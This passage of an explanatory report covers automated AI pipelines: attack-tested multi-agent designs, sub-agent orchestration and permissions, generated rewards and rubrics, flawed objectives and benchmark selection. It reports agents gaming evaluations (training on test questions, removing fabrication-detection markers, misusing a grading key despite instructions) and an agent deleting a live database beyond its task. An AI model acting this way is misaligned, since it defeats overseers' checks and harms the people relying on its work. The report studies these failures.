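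where τ_β is a run without an attack, τ_α is a run under the strongest attack, q measures quality and s measures safety. In each round the meta-agent proposes a system, a second model tries 25 attacks on it, and the five most damaging go back to the meta-agent along with the scores. Judge models rate quality and safety from 1 to 5, with 5 the best.

| Setting | Starting system, no attack | Starting system, attacked | MaMa system, attacked |
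|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

The starting systems already had common defences, including limits on which tools each agent could use. MaMa's designs often require three agents for an action, one to request it, one to draft it and one to approve it. The improvement also appeared when fixed rules, rather than a judge model, determined whether an attack had succeeded. The attack success rate fell from 56 to 17 percent in travel planning and from 47 to 25 percent in code generation. Quality stayed close to that of systems designed for quality alone.

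Preparing for more compromised agents was less successful. When the search used three compromised agents instead of one, the personal assistant's quality dropped from 3.4 to 1.5. The safety scores that Nöther and colleagues report also fell, from 4.6 to 4.0 for code generation and from 4.3 to 4.0 for financial articles, although they say that such systems are safer.

Adding quality and safety also lets a high score on one offset a low score on the other. With η = 1, the setting they used, a system with quality 5 and safety 3 ties with one that scores 4 on both. A firm that wants a minimum level of safety would have to reject designs below it before comparing totals. Neither method checks the purpose, so if the refund template never mentions referring hard cases to staff, an approving agent that works from the same template will approve the resulting mistakes.

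### Splitting a task while it runs

The agent that spawns and coordinates sub-agents is called an orchestrator. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines the process as a series of decisions. At each step, the orchestrator receives the current state and outputs an action. One possible action is to spawn a sub-agent, for which the orchestrator specifies a configuration that can include a role, a model, tools and local context. Several sub-agents can run at once, and each reports back to the orchestrator, which combines the results. The set of sub-agents does not exist before the run starts, so nobody can approve it in advance.

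Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, is a well-documented example. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls without predefined roles. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* lists higher limits of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for the model's successor, K2.6.

Moonshot AI trained the splitting itself, by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

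r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because without it the orchestrator tends to end up doing all the work alone. That term alone would encourage it to create sub-agents with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot AI calls "spurious parallelism" and treats as reward hacking. The second term therefore rewards the orchestrator for subtasks that sub-agents finish. The weights on both terms shrink to zero during training, so by the end the only reward is r_perf, which measures the quality of the final result. No term scores the instructions that the orchestrator writes or the steps a sub-agent takes on the way to a good result.

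Training also put pressure on time, through a measure called critical steps:

Critical steps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) )

The critical-step count adds the orchestrator's steps at each stage to those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes 2 steps and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30, the total is 54 steps, of which 32 are critical. Splitting the longest job into two of 15 steps cuts the critical steps to 17. Adding another sub-agent that spends 15 steps on nothing useful leaves the count at 17, so the measure penalises slow sub-agents but not unnecessary ones. Moonshot AI reports that on broad searches, a single agent needed 3 to 4.5 times as many critical steps as the swarm.

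Training did not change the sub-agents' weights. A correct final answer doesn't show that every sub-agent did well, so it is hard to know which ones to reward, as the website Prompt Engineering Guide explains. Public evidence of systems trained to split work among sub-agents is scarce. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies K2.5 as the only industrial system in its sample whose developer explicitly discloses this kind of training. The paper counts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as evidence of spawning sub-agents but not of training a system to split work.

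### What a sub-agent receives and what it returns

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the Claude Code documentation, gives more detail about what passes between agents. A sub-agent normally starts with a fresh context that contains only its own standing instructions, some details of its environment, and a task message that the parent agent writes. Most sub-agents also load the project's instruction files. Sub-agents don't receive the user's conversation with the parent or the files that the parent has already read, except for a "fork", which inherits the whole conversation.

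The purpose can therefore get lost in the task message. Suppose a client asks an agent to clear 600 disputed refunds, pay valid claims quickly and send hard cases to staff. The agent creates a sub-agent with the message "Decide whether to pay or refuse each claim." The sub-agent can't learn that it may send hard cases to staff unless its standing instructions or the project files mention this. It also can't ask the user, because Claude Code removes the question-asking tool from every sub-agent. Standing instructions are often in a saved file, so a person can review them beforehand, but the parent agent writes the task message during the run.

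By default, a sub-agent inherits most of its parent's tools and the parent's permission mode, which determines which actions need a person's approval. A user can give the sub-agent fewer tools or a stricter permission mode, but if the main conversation accepts file edits automatically or skips permission prompts, the sub-agent does the same, whatever its definition specifies. When a background sub-agent asks for permission and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the grant also covers the main conversation.

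Anthropic limits sub-agents to three layers below the main conversation and, in most sessions, blocks new ones while 20 are running. Users can change both limits, and there is no cap on the total number per session.

In Claude Code, a sub-agent returns a final report to its parent agent, not the full record of its work. Claude Code labels the report as a sub-agent's output and adds a notice that any instructions or claims of approval in it don't carry the user's authority. It also scans the report for text that imitates system messages or mentions permission settings, and marks what it finds. The scan doesn't delete anything or judge whether the text is malicious, so the permission checks on the parent's next action still matter.

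When sub-agents are nested in several layers, the user of an interactive session sees only the top sub-agent's summary. A finding from the third layer passes through two other agents' summaries before it reaches the user. The orchestrator's log also omits most of the work. In one of Moonshot AI's search tests, the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each sub-agent 100. If the orchestrator and ten sub-agents all reached their limits, someone who read only the orchestrator's steps would see about 1.5 percent of the total.

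## How machinery chooses an objective, and where the choice fails

Before a pipeline can train a model or search for an agent design, it needs a definition of success. The simplest option is a default metric for each type of task, such as accuracy for classification. Pioneer Agent picks its metric in roughly this way. A reviewer can learn a default's weaknesses once, such as that accuracy weights routine and hard refund emails equally. Newer systems write a reward, a rubric or a test for each task. These can fit the task much better, but the reviewer has to read a new one every time.

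### Rewards written as code

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write that reward as a program. They were looking for

R* = argmax over R of F(A_M(R))

where M is a simulated environment, R is a reward program, A_M(R) is the behaviour that training on R produces, and F is a fitness function that measures success at the task. GPT-4 received the environment's source code and a task description, and wrote 16 candidate rewards. The software trained a simulated robot on each one, measured the results with F, and returned the best reward to GPT-4 with statistics from the training run. After five rounds, repeated in five independent runs, the rewards beat those of expert engineers on 83 percent of 29 tasks.

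People supplied F for every task, so Eureka automated how to pursue a target that people had chosen. F also gave some protection against odd rewards. One reward that Ma and colleagues print, for turning an object in a robot hand, is 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × speed penalty. Above a speed v of 0.5, the penalty is e^(−5(v − 0.5)). This is close to 1 just above the threshold but only 0.007 at a speed of 1.5, so the penalty almost disappears for the fast spins that its name suggests it should discourage. The system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) first tests whether generated code runs and returns output of the right shape and type, and this reward would pass that test.

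In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write extra rewards for small grid puzzles, such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. The model either wrote a reward once or revised it up to three times after short training runs. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, averaged over ten repeats.

| Puzzle | No extra reward | Generated once | Generated and revised | Written by people |
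|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

The one-shot results on DoorKey had a standard deviation of 47 points, so most of the rewards worked either very well or hardly at all. One failed reward paid 0.02 points for every step forward, so the agent learned to walk in circles and solved about 5 percent of the puzzles. Other rewards contained interface errors, such as the wrong number for an action. These errors disappeared when the prompt fully described the environment's interface. When three models, including the much stronger Claude Opus 5, got that fuller prompt from the start, revision no longer had a statistically reliable benefit. On LavaGap and FourRooms, even the human-written rewards did worse than no extra reward.

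Agents can also choose among existing rewards. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects, downloads or writes a reward function for each query. The system judged 90.4 percent of cases correctly on a standard benchmark, compared with 87.2 percent for the best single reward model. A Llama model trained with it averaged 41.7 across mathematics, code, translation and conversation, while one trained on rewards the researchers picked for each field averaged 33.6. But that low average probably reflects how the training went as much as the choice of target. The mathematics reward they picked was based on correct final answers, which is also what the test measured, yet the model's score on school mathematics fell from 60.5 to 42.4.

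### Generated rubrics and tests

Code can check a number or a robot's position, but many office tasks need a rubric, which a judge model applies to each answer. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested such rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers where people had already decided which was better. DeepSeek-v3.2 agreed with the human choice 57.8 percent of the time when it used a rubric it had written itself, and 84.9 percent when it used one written by experts. The gap was between 22 and 28 points for all seven models compared, and more computing didn't close it. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0 to 46.8 percent.

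The rubrics' main weakness was missing criteria. Five rubric generators recovered between 26 and 54 percent of the experts' criteria. In a simple example from *RubricArmor* (2026), a rubric checks only whether an answer names the right capital city, so an answer that adds a false fact still gets full marks. *RubricRAG* (2026) similarly found that generated medical rubrics captured some of the general intent but missed detailed clinical criteria.

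Zhang and colleagues chose pairs in which the worse answer looked better, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary work. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated generated rubrics for 60 agent tasks at 4.1 out of 5 for completeness, and the rubrics came within 0.4 points of expert-written ones on every measure. The generated rubrics still sometimes missed edge cases, such as a website's limit on how often an agent may send requests. Rubric generation is also improving. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) generates several rubrics, keeps the one that best separates good answers from bad, and then adds missing criteria and removes shallow ones. Its scores agreed with expert rubrics 9 percent better than those of the best rival generator, though this comparison doesn't show how close any generator comes to an expert.

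A pipeline can also generate both a task and its test. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an author agent writes a new training task and the program that grades it, and a target model then attempts the task. Since one misunderstanding could affect both the task and the grading program, a separate analyst model writes a rubric that the author agent never sees.

An objective may change during training even after someone has approved it. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (November 2026) describes an agent that works inside a training run and can change the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. Its headline results come from new layers, which, for instance, raised accuracy on a set of classical algorithms from 33 to 79 percent at problem sizes missing from the training data. But because the agent can also change the objective, a reviewer who reads only the starting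 specification could approve an objective that the agent later changes. The company expects a future in which people set "only the goal and the rules".

### When the score measures something else

The best-documented example of a wrong objective comes from US health care, where people chose it without an automated pipeline. Health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. They wanted to find the patients who needed the most care, but the algorithm's objective was to predict patients' medical costs for the following year.

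Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital. They asked whether a given risk score R meant the same thing for both groups:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with similar scores had roughly similar costs. In the top 5 percent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

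The reason was that the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of illnesses. An accurate prediction of cost was therefore a biased prediction of need, even though the algorithm never received a patient's race. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the gap in health would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also trained new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7 percent when it was chronic illness.

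Doctors reviewed many of the cases, but their reviews corrected little of the error. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing by predicted illness within the same score bands would have given 26.9 percent.

Cost was an understandable target. The programmes aimed partly to save money, the data were readily available, and an actuaries' review of ten widely used algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted cost. A pipeline that followed common practice would probably have chosen cost too. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved it. The comparison with illness records exposed the problem because the developers had not trained on that measure. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments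 Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health, which reduced the bias by more than 80 percent on one measure.

### When a constraint is missing

An objective can measure the right thing and still permit an unacceptable way of achieving it. In RubricBench's safety cases, choosing the right answer often depends on judging when to refuse a request. Gemini-3-Flash chose the better answer in 25.3 percent of these cases with its own rubrics and in 91.3 percent with rubrics written by experts. The generated rubrics often lacked limits that the experts had included.

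*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reported incident at the company PocketOS. A coding agent was working on a task meant for the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The instruction did not enforce that limit, and the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them. A test that checked only whether the task was completed would not have penalised the deletion.

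### When the trade-off is accidental

Any objective with two aims needs a weight between them, and software can choose that weight without anyone noticing. Suppose the instruction to save staff time leads the pipeline to score each refund sorter as

accuracy − λ × share of emails referred to staff

On the earlier test, a perfect sorter refers 30 of the 500 emails, or 6 percent, and scores 1 − 0.06λ. The candidate that never refers scores 0.94, so it beats the perfect sorter if λ is above 1. Setting λ to 2 in a template would remove referrals from every sorter in the family, even though the value looks harmless.

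In *medR* (2026), a reward program that GPT-5 wrote for treating sepsis scored 0.73 on survival but only 0.50 on competence, which suggests that the resulting policy relied on inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment. The paper promotes a rival method, so the comparison may favour that method.

Ma and colleagues also found that a person could notice an aim that the fitness function left out. When they replaced the function with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran, the resulting gait was slower but safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 users preferred it.

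### When nobody should build the task

Some requests have no good objective. One instruction in RubricBench calls for a program that converts every possible query from one database language to another, which isn't realistic. The experts' rubric required an answer to admit this and define what it could cover. The generated rubric required particular programming libraries and coverage of "all cases", so the honest answer failed and one that falsely claimed to be complete passed.

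Other tasks are possible but unwise to automate. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, in an essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, argue that a more accurate model for predictive policing wouldn't solve many of the ethical problems in the criminal legal system. One of their warning signs is that ethnic origin or another demographic trait influences nearly every piece of data the model would use. A better metric doesn't help in such a case, and a pipeline that must return a product for every request can't decline the task.

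### An agent that chose what to measure

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes AutoBenchmark, which gave an agent almost the whole job of choosing an objective. The agent, which ran on Muse Spark 1.1, had to decide which ability of AI research agents to test, find sources, and write ten tasks with reference solutions and marking criteria. Two models attempted the tasks, and the agent revised the benchmark over ten rounds to make it harder. A judge model reviewed each version for validity, correctness, feasibility, usefulness and overall quality, and only versions that passed all five checks could be the basis for the next round.

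The researchers varied how much direction a person gave the agent. It had only general rules in one condition, a one-sentence aim in another, and a detailed specification with source material selected by the person in a third. Rebuttal Bench tests whether an agent can tell if authors have answered a reviewer's criticism, and Graveyard Bench tests whether it avoids research ideas that have already failed. The scores below come from two models that were not used in the revisions, and a lower score means a harder benchmark.

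| Benchmark and direction | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice, no direction | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench, one sentence | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench, detailed direction | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench, one sentence | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench, detailed direction | 52 | 84.4 |

Without direction, the agent's best benchmark left a strong model almost no room to improve. Detailed direction made a large difference on Rebuttal Bench, but one sentence of direction made much less difference for Nemotron and the models inside the loop. The contrast is weaker for Opus 5, where one sentence accounts for about 15 of the 32 points between the unaided benchmark and the detailed version of Rebuttal Bench.

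A fourth condition let a person intervene during the work. On SilentTrain Bench, which tests whether agents can repair hidden faults in training code, progress appeared to stall after five rounds. The researchers then split the run into two copies and gave one of them three instructions: set a job that takes several hours, use complete files, and test how the repaired code behaves. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the best version from that copy and 88.1 on the best version from the copy that continued without intervention.

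The scores couldn't show whether a benchmark was sound. A low score may come from a hard task, an impossible requirement or a faulty marking program, and a high one from an easy task or leaked answers. The judge found notes in one set of evidence files that gave away the answers. It also found that a cited book chapter was a copy of a university homepage, a fault that could occur with any score. In the unaided run, Muse Spark scored 100 on each of the first three versions, but the first failed all five quality checks and the third failed two. On Rebuttal Bench, the judge rejected one version as infeasible, although it had the lowest score so far, 47.4, and a pipeline that selected only for difficulty would have kept it.

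The judge was Muse Spark itself, so it may share the agent's blind spots. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026), which presents another automatic benchmark builder, also reports that light human review is still useful.

The unaided condition was a single run, and the agent chose a different subject from those people set. Its score of 98.0 could therefore reflect an unlucky choice as much as the lack of direction. Comparing one sentence of direction with detailed direction on the same benchmark gives better evidence, but the detailed condition also supplied selected sources, so the effect of the instructions alone is unknown. Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve.

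### Whether a model can infer the purpose

A defender of automatic objectives could argue that a capable model doesn't need all this direction, because it can infer the purpose from a task description, as a good new employee would. The argument has four premises:

1. The description, together with general knowledge and any supplied files, contains enough information to identify the purpose.
2. A capable model can work out the purpose from that information.
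3. The model can turn the purpose into a suitable objective.
4. When information is missing, the model notices and either asks or stops.

If all four are true, nobody needs to choose each objective by hand.

The evidence that software can choose objectives well is strongest when it is given a known purpose to turn into an objective. Eureka's rewards often beat those written by experts, and revised rewards did very well on some of the grid puzzles. In those experiments, however, people had already defined success, and the software used their definition to discard bad rewards. A pipeline that must also write that definition, F, does not have this human-made check.

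The premise that the description contains enough information is more doubtful. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 48 tasks with full instructions, then made the goal, context or constraints vague or missing. The completion rate fell by 57.2 points when the goal was unclear. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but they lowered compliance with the intended constraints by 73.0 points. This drop in compliance counts against the premise, because better reasoning can't recover a client's private rule from a description that omits it. The defender can fairly say that the drop isn't evidence of poor reasoning, since nobody can be expected to follow a rule they have never seen.

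The pipeline could also read the client's policies and old emails, which would supply many of the missing facts, and a firm should do this where it can. But this wouldn't settle a conflict the client has never settled, such as how much a care programme should value saving money over treating the sickest patients.

The rubric experiments bear on whether a model can work out the purpose when it has the information it needs. Zhang and colleagues wrote the expert rubrics from the instructions alone, so the experts had no extra information, yet the models still missed about half or more of the experts' criteria. The models in that test are no longer the strongest available, and AdaRubric's expert ratings were much more encouraging. Models may become able to work out the purpose of many routine tasks, if they can't already.

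Agents seem to find it harder to notice when information is missing. Ji and colleagues tested coding agents on 2,208 versions of 69 tasks, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, the target and the possible damage. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs. Signs that a mistake would affect a shared live system barely made them more cautious. The agents ran with confirmation prompts switched off, so a firm could reduce the problem by requiring approval for risky actions, if someone was available to give it. Huang and colleagues estimate that most constraint violations would have remained even if agents had received full answers to the questions they asked.

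A generated objective can even train a model to guess at missing information instead of asking for it. Another RubricBench instruction asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric favoured an answer that asked for the rate, while the generated rubric favoured one that assumed 3 percent and calculated a figure.

The best remaining defense of automatically chosen objectives is that people choose badly too, as the health-care case proves. Automatic objectives only need to be better than the human ones they replace, and they may well be for a small task that nobody would otherwise examine. A pipeline could also have trained one model to predict cost and another to predict illness, then compared the patients each selected, for far less money than a manual study. But it would have needed illness records as well as bills, and a reason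 to compare the results by race.

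## How a pipeline can raise its score without doing the task

Even with a well-chosen objective, a high score doesn't guarantee a good product. A pipeline that tests many candidates may keep one that scored well by luck. Two candidates with equal scores may behave very differently on inputs the test leaves out. And an agent that builds models may turn to reward hacking, which means raising the score in ways that don't serve the task's purpose, such as training a model on the test questions. New test questions are enough to reveal a lucky score. Finding hidden differences takes unusual questions, and detecting reward hacking may require someone to check how the agent got its score.

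### Luck in picking the best candidate

A candidate's measured score is its true quality plus noise:

Sᵢ = qᵢ + εᵢ

Part of the noise comes from which examples are in the test. If a refund sorter is right 88 percent of the time, its score on a test of 260 emails will vary around 88 percent with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Suppose a pipeline tests n equally good candidates whose noise is independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. On average, the best score will exceed the candidates' true quality by c(n) × σ, where c(n) is the expected largest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution.

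| Candidates tested | c(n) | Overstatement when σ is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 7.7 |

If all 100 sorters are 88 percent accurate, the highest-scoring one will appear to be about 93 percent accurate. A client who requires 90 percent accuracy will almost always get a sorter that falls short.

When a pipeline picks the highest-scoring candidate for each product, the winning score tends to be too high. These errors don't cancel out across the back-office firm's 10,000 products, as ordinary measurement errors largely would. The firm could report an average accuracy of 93 percent for its whole catalogue when the true figure is 88.

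Real searches are usually less misleading than this. Candidates are usually scored on the same test, so an unusually hard batch of emails lowers all their scores together and doesn't affect which one wins. If the noise in any two candidates' scores has a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement for 100 candidates halves to 2.5 points. Candidates also differ in true quality, and if that varies as much as the noise does, the highest of 100 scores will be about 7 points above the average, and about half of that lead will reflect better quality. A wider search can therefore find a better product even though it makes the winning score less trustworthy.

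The remedy is to score the winner once on examples that played no part in the search. The new score is about as likely to be too low as too high. Rescoring can't recover a better candidate that the pipeline discarded, and if the same teacher labels the new examples, it won't reveal the teacher's mistakes. It also stops working if the pipeline searches again after a disappointing result and retests on the same examples, because those examples are then part of the search.

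### Equal scores, different behaviour

A training process is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained sets of models that differed only in details such as the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. The models in a set scored nearly the same on ordinary test data but performed differently on stress tests, such as pixelated photographs or, for a medical model, eye images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Developers could not tell from the ordinary score which seed had produced the more robust model.

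Rare inputs make the problem hard to see. Suppose one refund email in 1,000 comes from someone closing a dead relative's account. A random test of 500 emails has a 61 percent chance of containing none. If it contains one, a wrong answer lowers the score by only 0.2 points, which is well within the noise. Yet a client who receives 50,000 refund emails a year will get about 50 of these. The firm also trains its 200 refund sorters separately, so testing one on these emails doesn't show how the others handle them.

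In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted small puzzle worlds in which the agent can see its reward but not a separate measure of safety. Both frontier and mid-sized models earned high rewards but did poorly on the safety measure, even though no training had taught them to do this.

A pipeline could look for such differences with little effort by giving several equally scored candidates the same unlabelled emails and sending staff only the ones on which the candidates disagree. This would miss any mistake that all the candidates share, but it needs no correct answers in advance.

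### Agents that train models against a benchmark

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could improve a model once someone had chosen the target. In each run, the agent received a small base model, one benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on an H100 (a data-centre graphics processor), but no starter code or training data. The four base models had between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and the seven benchmarks covered competition mathematics, school mathematics, graduate-level science, Python programming, function calling (writing a correct request to a software tool), creative writing and health advice. The leading agents attempted all 28 combinations three times, for 84 runs each.

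The rules forbade agents to train on test data, change the evaluation code or fine-tune any other model. A language-model judge inspected each run's code and data, and a run that broke the rules received the untrained base model's score. These are some of the results from March 2026, in percent, where the overall figure is a weighted average of all seven benchmarks.

| Who trained the models | Overall | Function calling | School mathematics | Python |
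|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companies that made them | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6 | 62.8 | 45.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4 | 52.5 | 55.9 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 31.1 | 48.2 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 42.3 | 39.1 | 22.7 |
| Nobody (base models, examples in the prompt) | 18.1 | 1.7 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 1.8 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
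| Nobody (base models, no examples) | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 12.8 |

In one of the larger gains, an agent raised a Gemma model's score on function calling to 89 percent, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. However, Google had trained its version for many tasks, while the agent trained only for function calling.

Models with the same overall score can also differ widely on individual tasks. The models that Gemini 3 Pro trained tied overall with base models that had no further training, but only the trained ones could call functions with any reliability. The ranking depends heavily on function calling, although Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the benchmark, describes the overall score as a measure of broad competence rather than of performance on any single task. Removing the function-calling benchmark and keeping the other weights in proportion moves GPT-5.4 from fourth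 place to a narrow first.

Chance also affects scores. The overall scores of agents with three runs had standard deviations between 0.8 and 4.5 points, so the 1.6-point gap between first and second place could easily be chance. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8 percent on function calling, with a standard deviation of 50.8. With three runs, one must have scored about 89 and the other two close to the base models' 1.5, so a firm that ran this agent only once could have seen either result.

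### How the agents cheated

When Rank and colleagues extended the benchmark to more agents, the judge flagged five of them a total of 23 times for contamination, meaning that test questions or answers were in the training data. Most often, an agent had trained on the benchmark's questions. Others copied questions into files they described as synthetic examples, or wrote training data around the specific questions their model had failed. The least obvious kind of contamination came from using a public dataset that contained problems derived from the benchmark, which could have been accidental. One agent, Kimi K2.5, abandoned training after repeated failures and submitted a ready-made model.

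Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, received 12 of the 23 flags over its 84 runs. Eight of its flags were for Python programming, which accounted for only 12 of the runs, and none of those eight involved the base model SmolLM3. If each flag was for a separate run, the judge flagged eight of the nine Python runs on the other three base models. The penalty for flagged runs helps explain the agent's poor Python score, but the agent still came first overall.

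Many agents left obvious evidence of what they had done. MiniMax M2.5 wrote in a code comment that it was repeating the data to overfit to the science benchmark, and Kimi K2.5 explained its substitution in the script that carried it out. A reviewer would have caught both by reading the code, but might have been impressed by the scores alone. Other cases were harder to spot. Claude Opus 4.6 once changed the names of copied functions but kept their logic and test cases.

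It isn't always clear whether a model trained on test questions deliberately. The website that hosts the function-calling benchmark labels a file "train" although it contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it. That may have been a mistake, but the score is just as worthless as if it had been deliberate.

The same agent broke another rule after apparently forgetting it. The researchers had given agents a password-like key to an OpenAI model so that the evaluation script could use that model as a grader, and had explicitly told them not to use the key for anything else. About two and a half hours into a creative-writing run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it wasn't allowed to use the key to generate training data. At around hour seven, after several failed training attempts, it did so anyway, without mentioning the rule. Rank and colleagues think the instruction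 had probably dropped out of the agent's context, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. A key that worked only for grading would have prevented this whether or not the agent remembered the rule.

An agent can also disable the check itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), the design search that rewrites its own agents' code, sometimes produced agents that claimed to have run tests they had never run. Its developers added a score that detected such fabrication using markers in the agents' logs that showed when a tool had really run. One descendant earned a perfect score by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the fabrication continued undetected. The developers found out from the record they kept of each version's changes.

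### Shortcuts in the data itself

File permissions can protect an evaluation script, but some shortcuts are in the data the agent has to use. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents three kinds of prediction task with such a shortcut built in. Each agent could repeatedly score its program on a public test, while the researchers held back a second test in which the shortcut didn't work.

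In one task, many examples came from the same source, such as one user or device. The quantity to predict was

y = β·x + b + noise

where x stands for 50 measured features and β·x is the part they can predict. The offset b belongs to the source and has no connection to the features. Because the same sources appeared in the training data and the public test, an agent could average a source's past values and recover b. This gave an excellent public score and no help at all with a new source. A refund sorter could go wrong in the same way. If the pipeline splits a client's old emails at random, the same customers appear on both sides, and the sorter may learn whose claims usually get paid rather than which claims are valid. Testing it on fresh emails would expose the problem only if they came from different customers.

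The second task had near-copies of test examples in the training data. In the third, the labels were random coin flips, so the honest result was to report that there was nothing to learn. Judge models classified 82.5 percent of runs on the shared-source task as reward hacking, 72.5 percent on the near-copy task and 16.3 percent on the coin-flip task. The average across the three tasks was 57.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1 percent, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8 percent. However, more than half of Kimi's runs logged no experiments, and its rate among the runs that logged any was 46.8 percent.

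The word "cheating" is too strong for some of these runs. Under the judges' instructions, a program counted as reward hacking if ordinary optimisation had led it to a shortcut that failed on the second test, even if the agent had broken no rule. An agent told only to get the lowest error could reasonably try looking up a source's past values.

The more informative runs are therefore the half in which the prompt warned agents not to rely on overlapping sources, duplicates and similar shortcuts. With the warning, the hacking rate fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by about 8 points. Six of the seven agents had noticed the shortcut in at least 88 percent of the runs that both judges classified as hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro usually described the shortcut as a successful strategy and questioned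 it in only 1.1 percent of those runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7 percent but still submitted the program.

Prasad and colleagues also ran PostTrainBench without the four rules that forbid specific kinds of cheating. Claude cheated in four of five runs on the Python benchmark, and one of the resulting models reached 99.4 percent within two hours. In another small trial, asking agents to log every experiment seemed to reduce cheating, from two of three runs to none of three. The effect didn't carry over to the larger study, where logging was already standard. Asking agents to assess each experiment's validity as they logged it made almost no difference in that study. Hacking occurred in 56.3 percent of runs with the request and 55.6 percent without it.

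### Whether more capable agents cheat more

In 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described models that exploited bugs in its scoring code even though they could recognise, when asked, that users wouldn't want this. Rank and colleagues suggested that cheating increases with ability, because stronger agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Claude Opus 4.6 fits that account, as it was both the best and the most frequently flagged agent in PostTrainBench. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no flags, and two agents near the bottom, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, also broke the rules. An agent with no flags on one test may still cheat on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in 62.2 percent of its runs in BaitBench.

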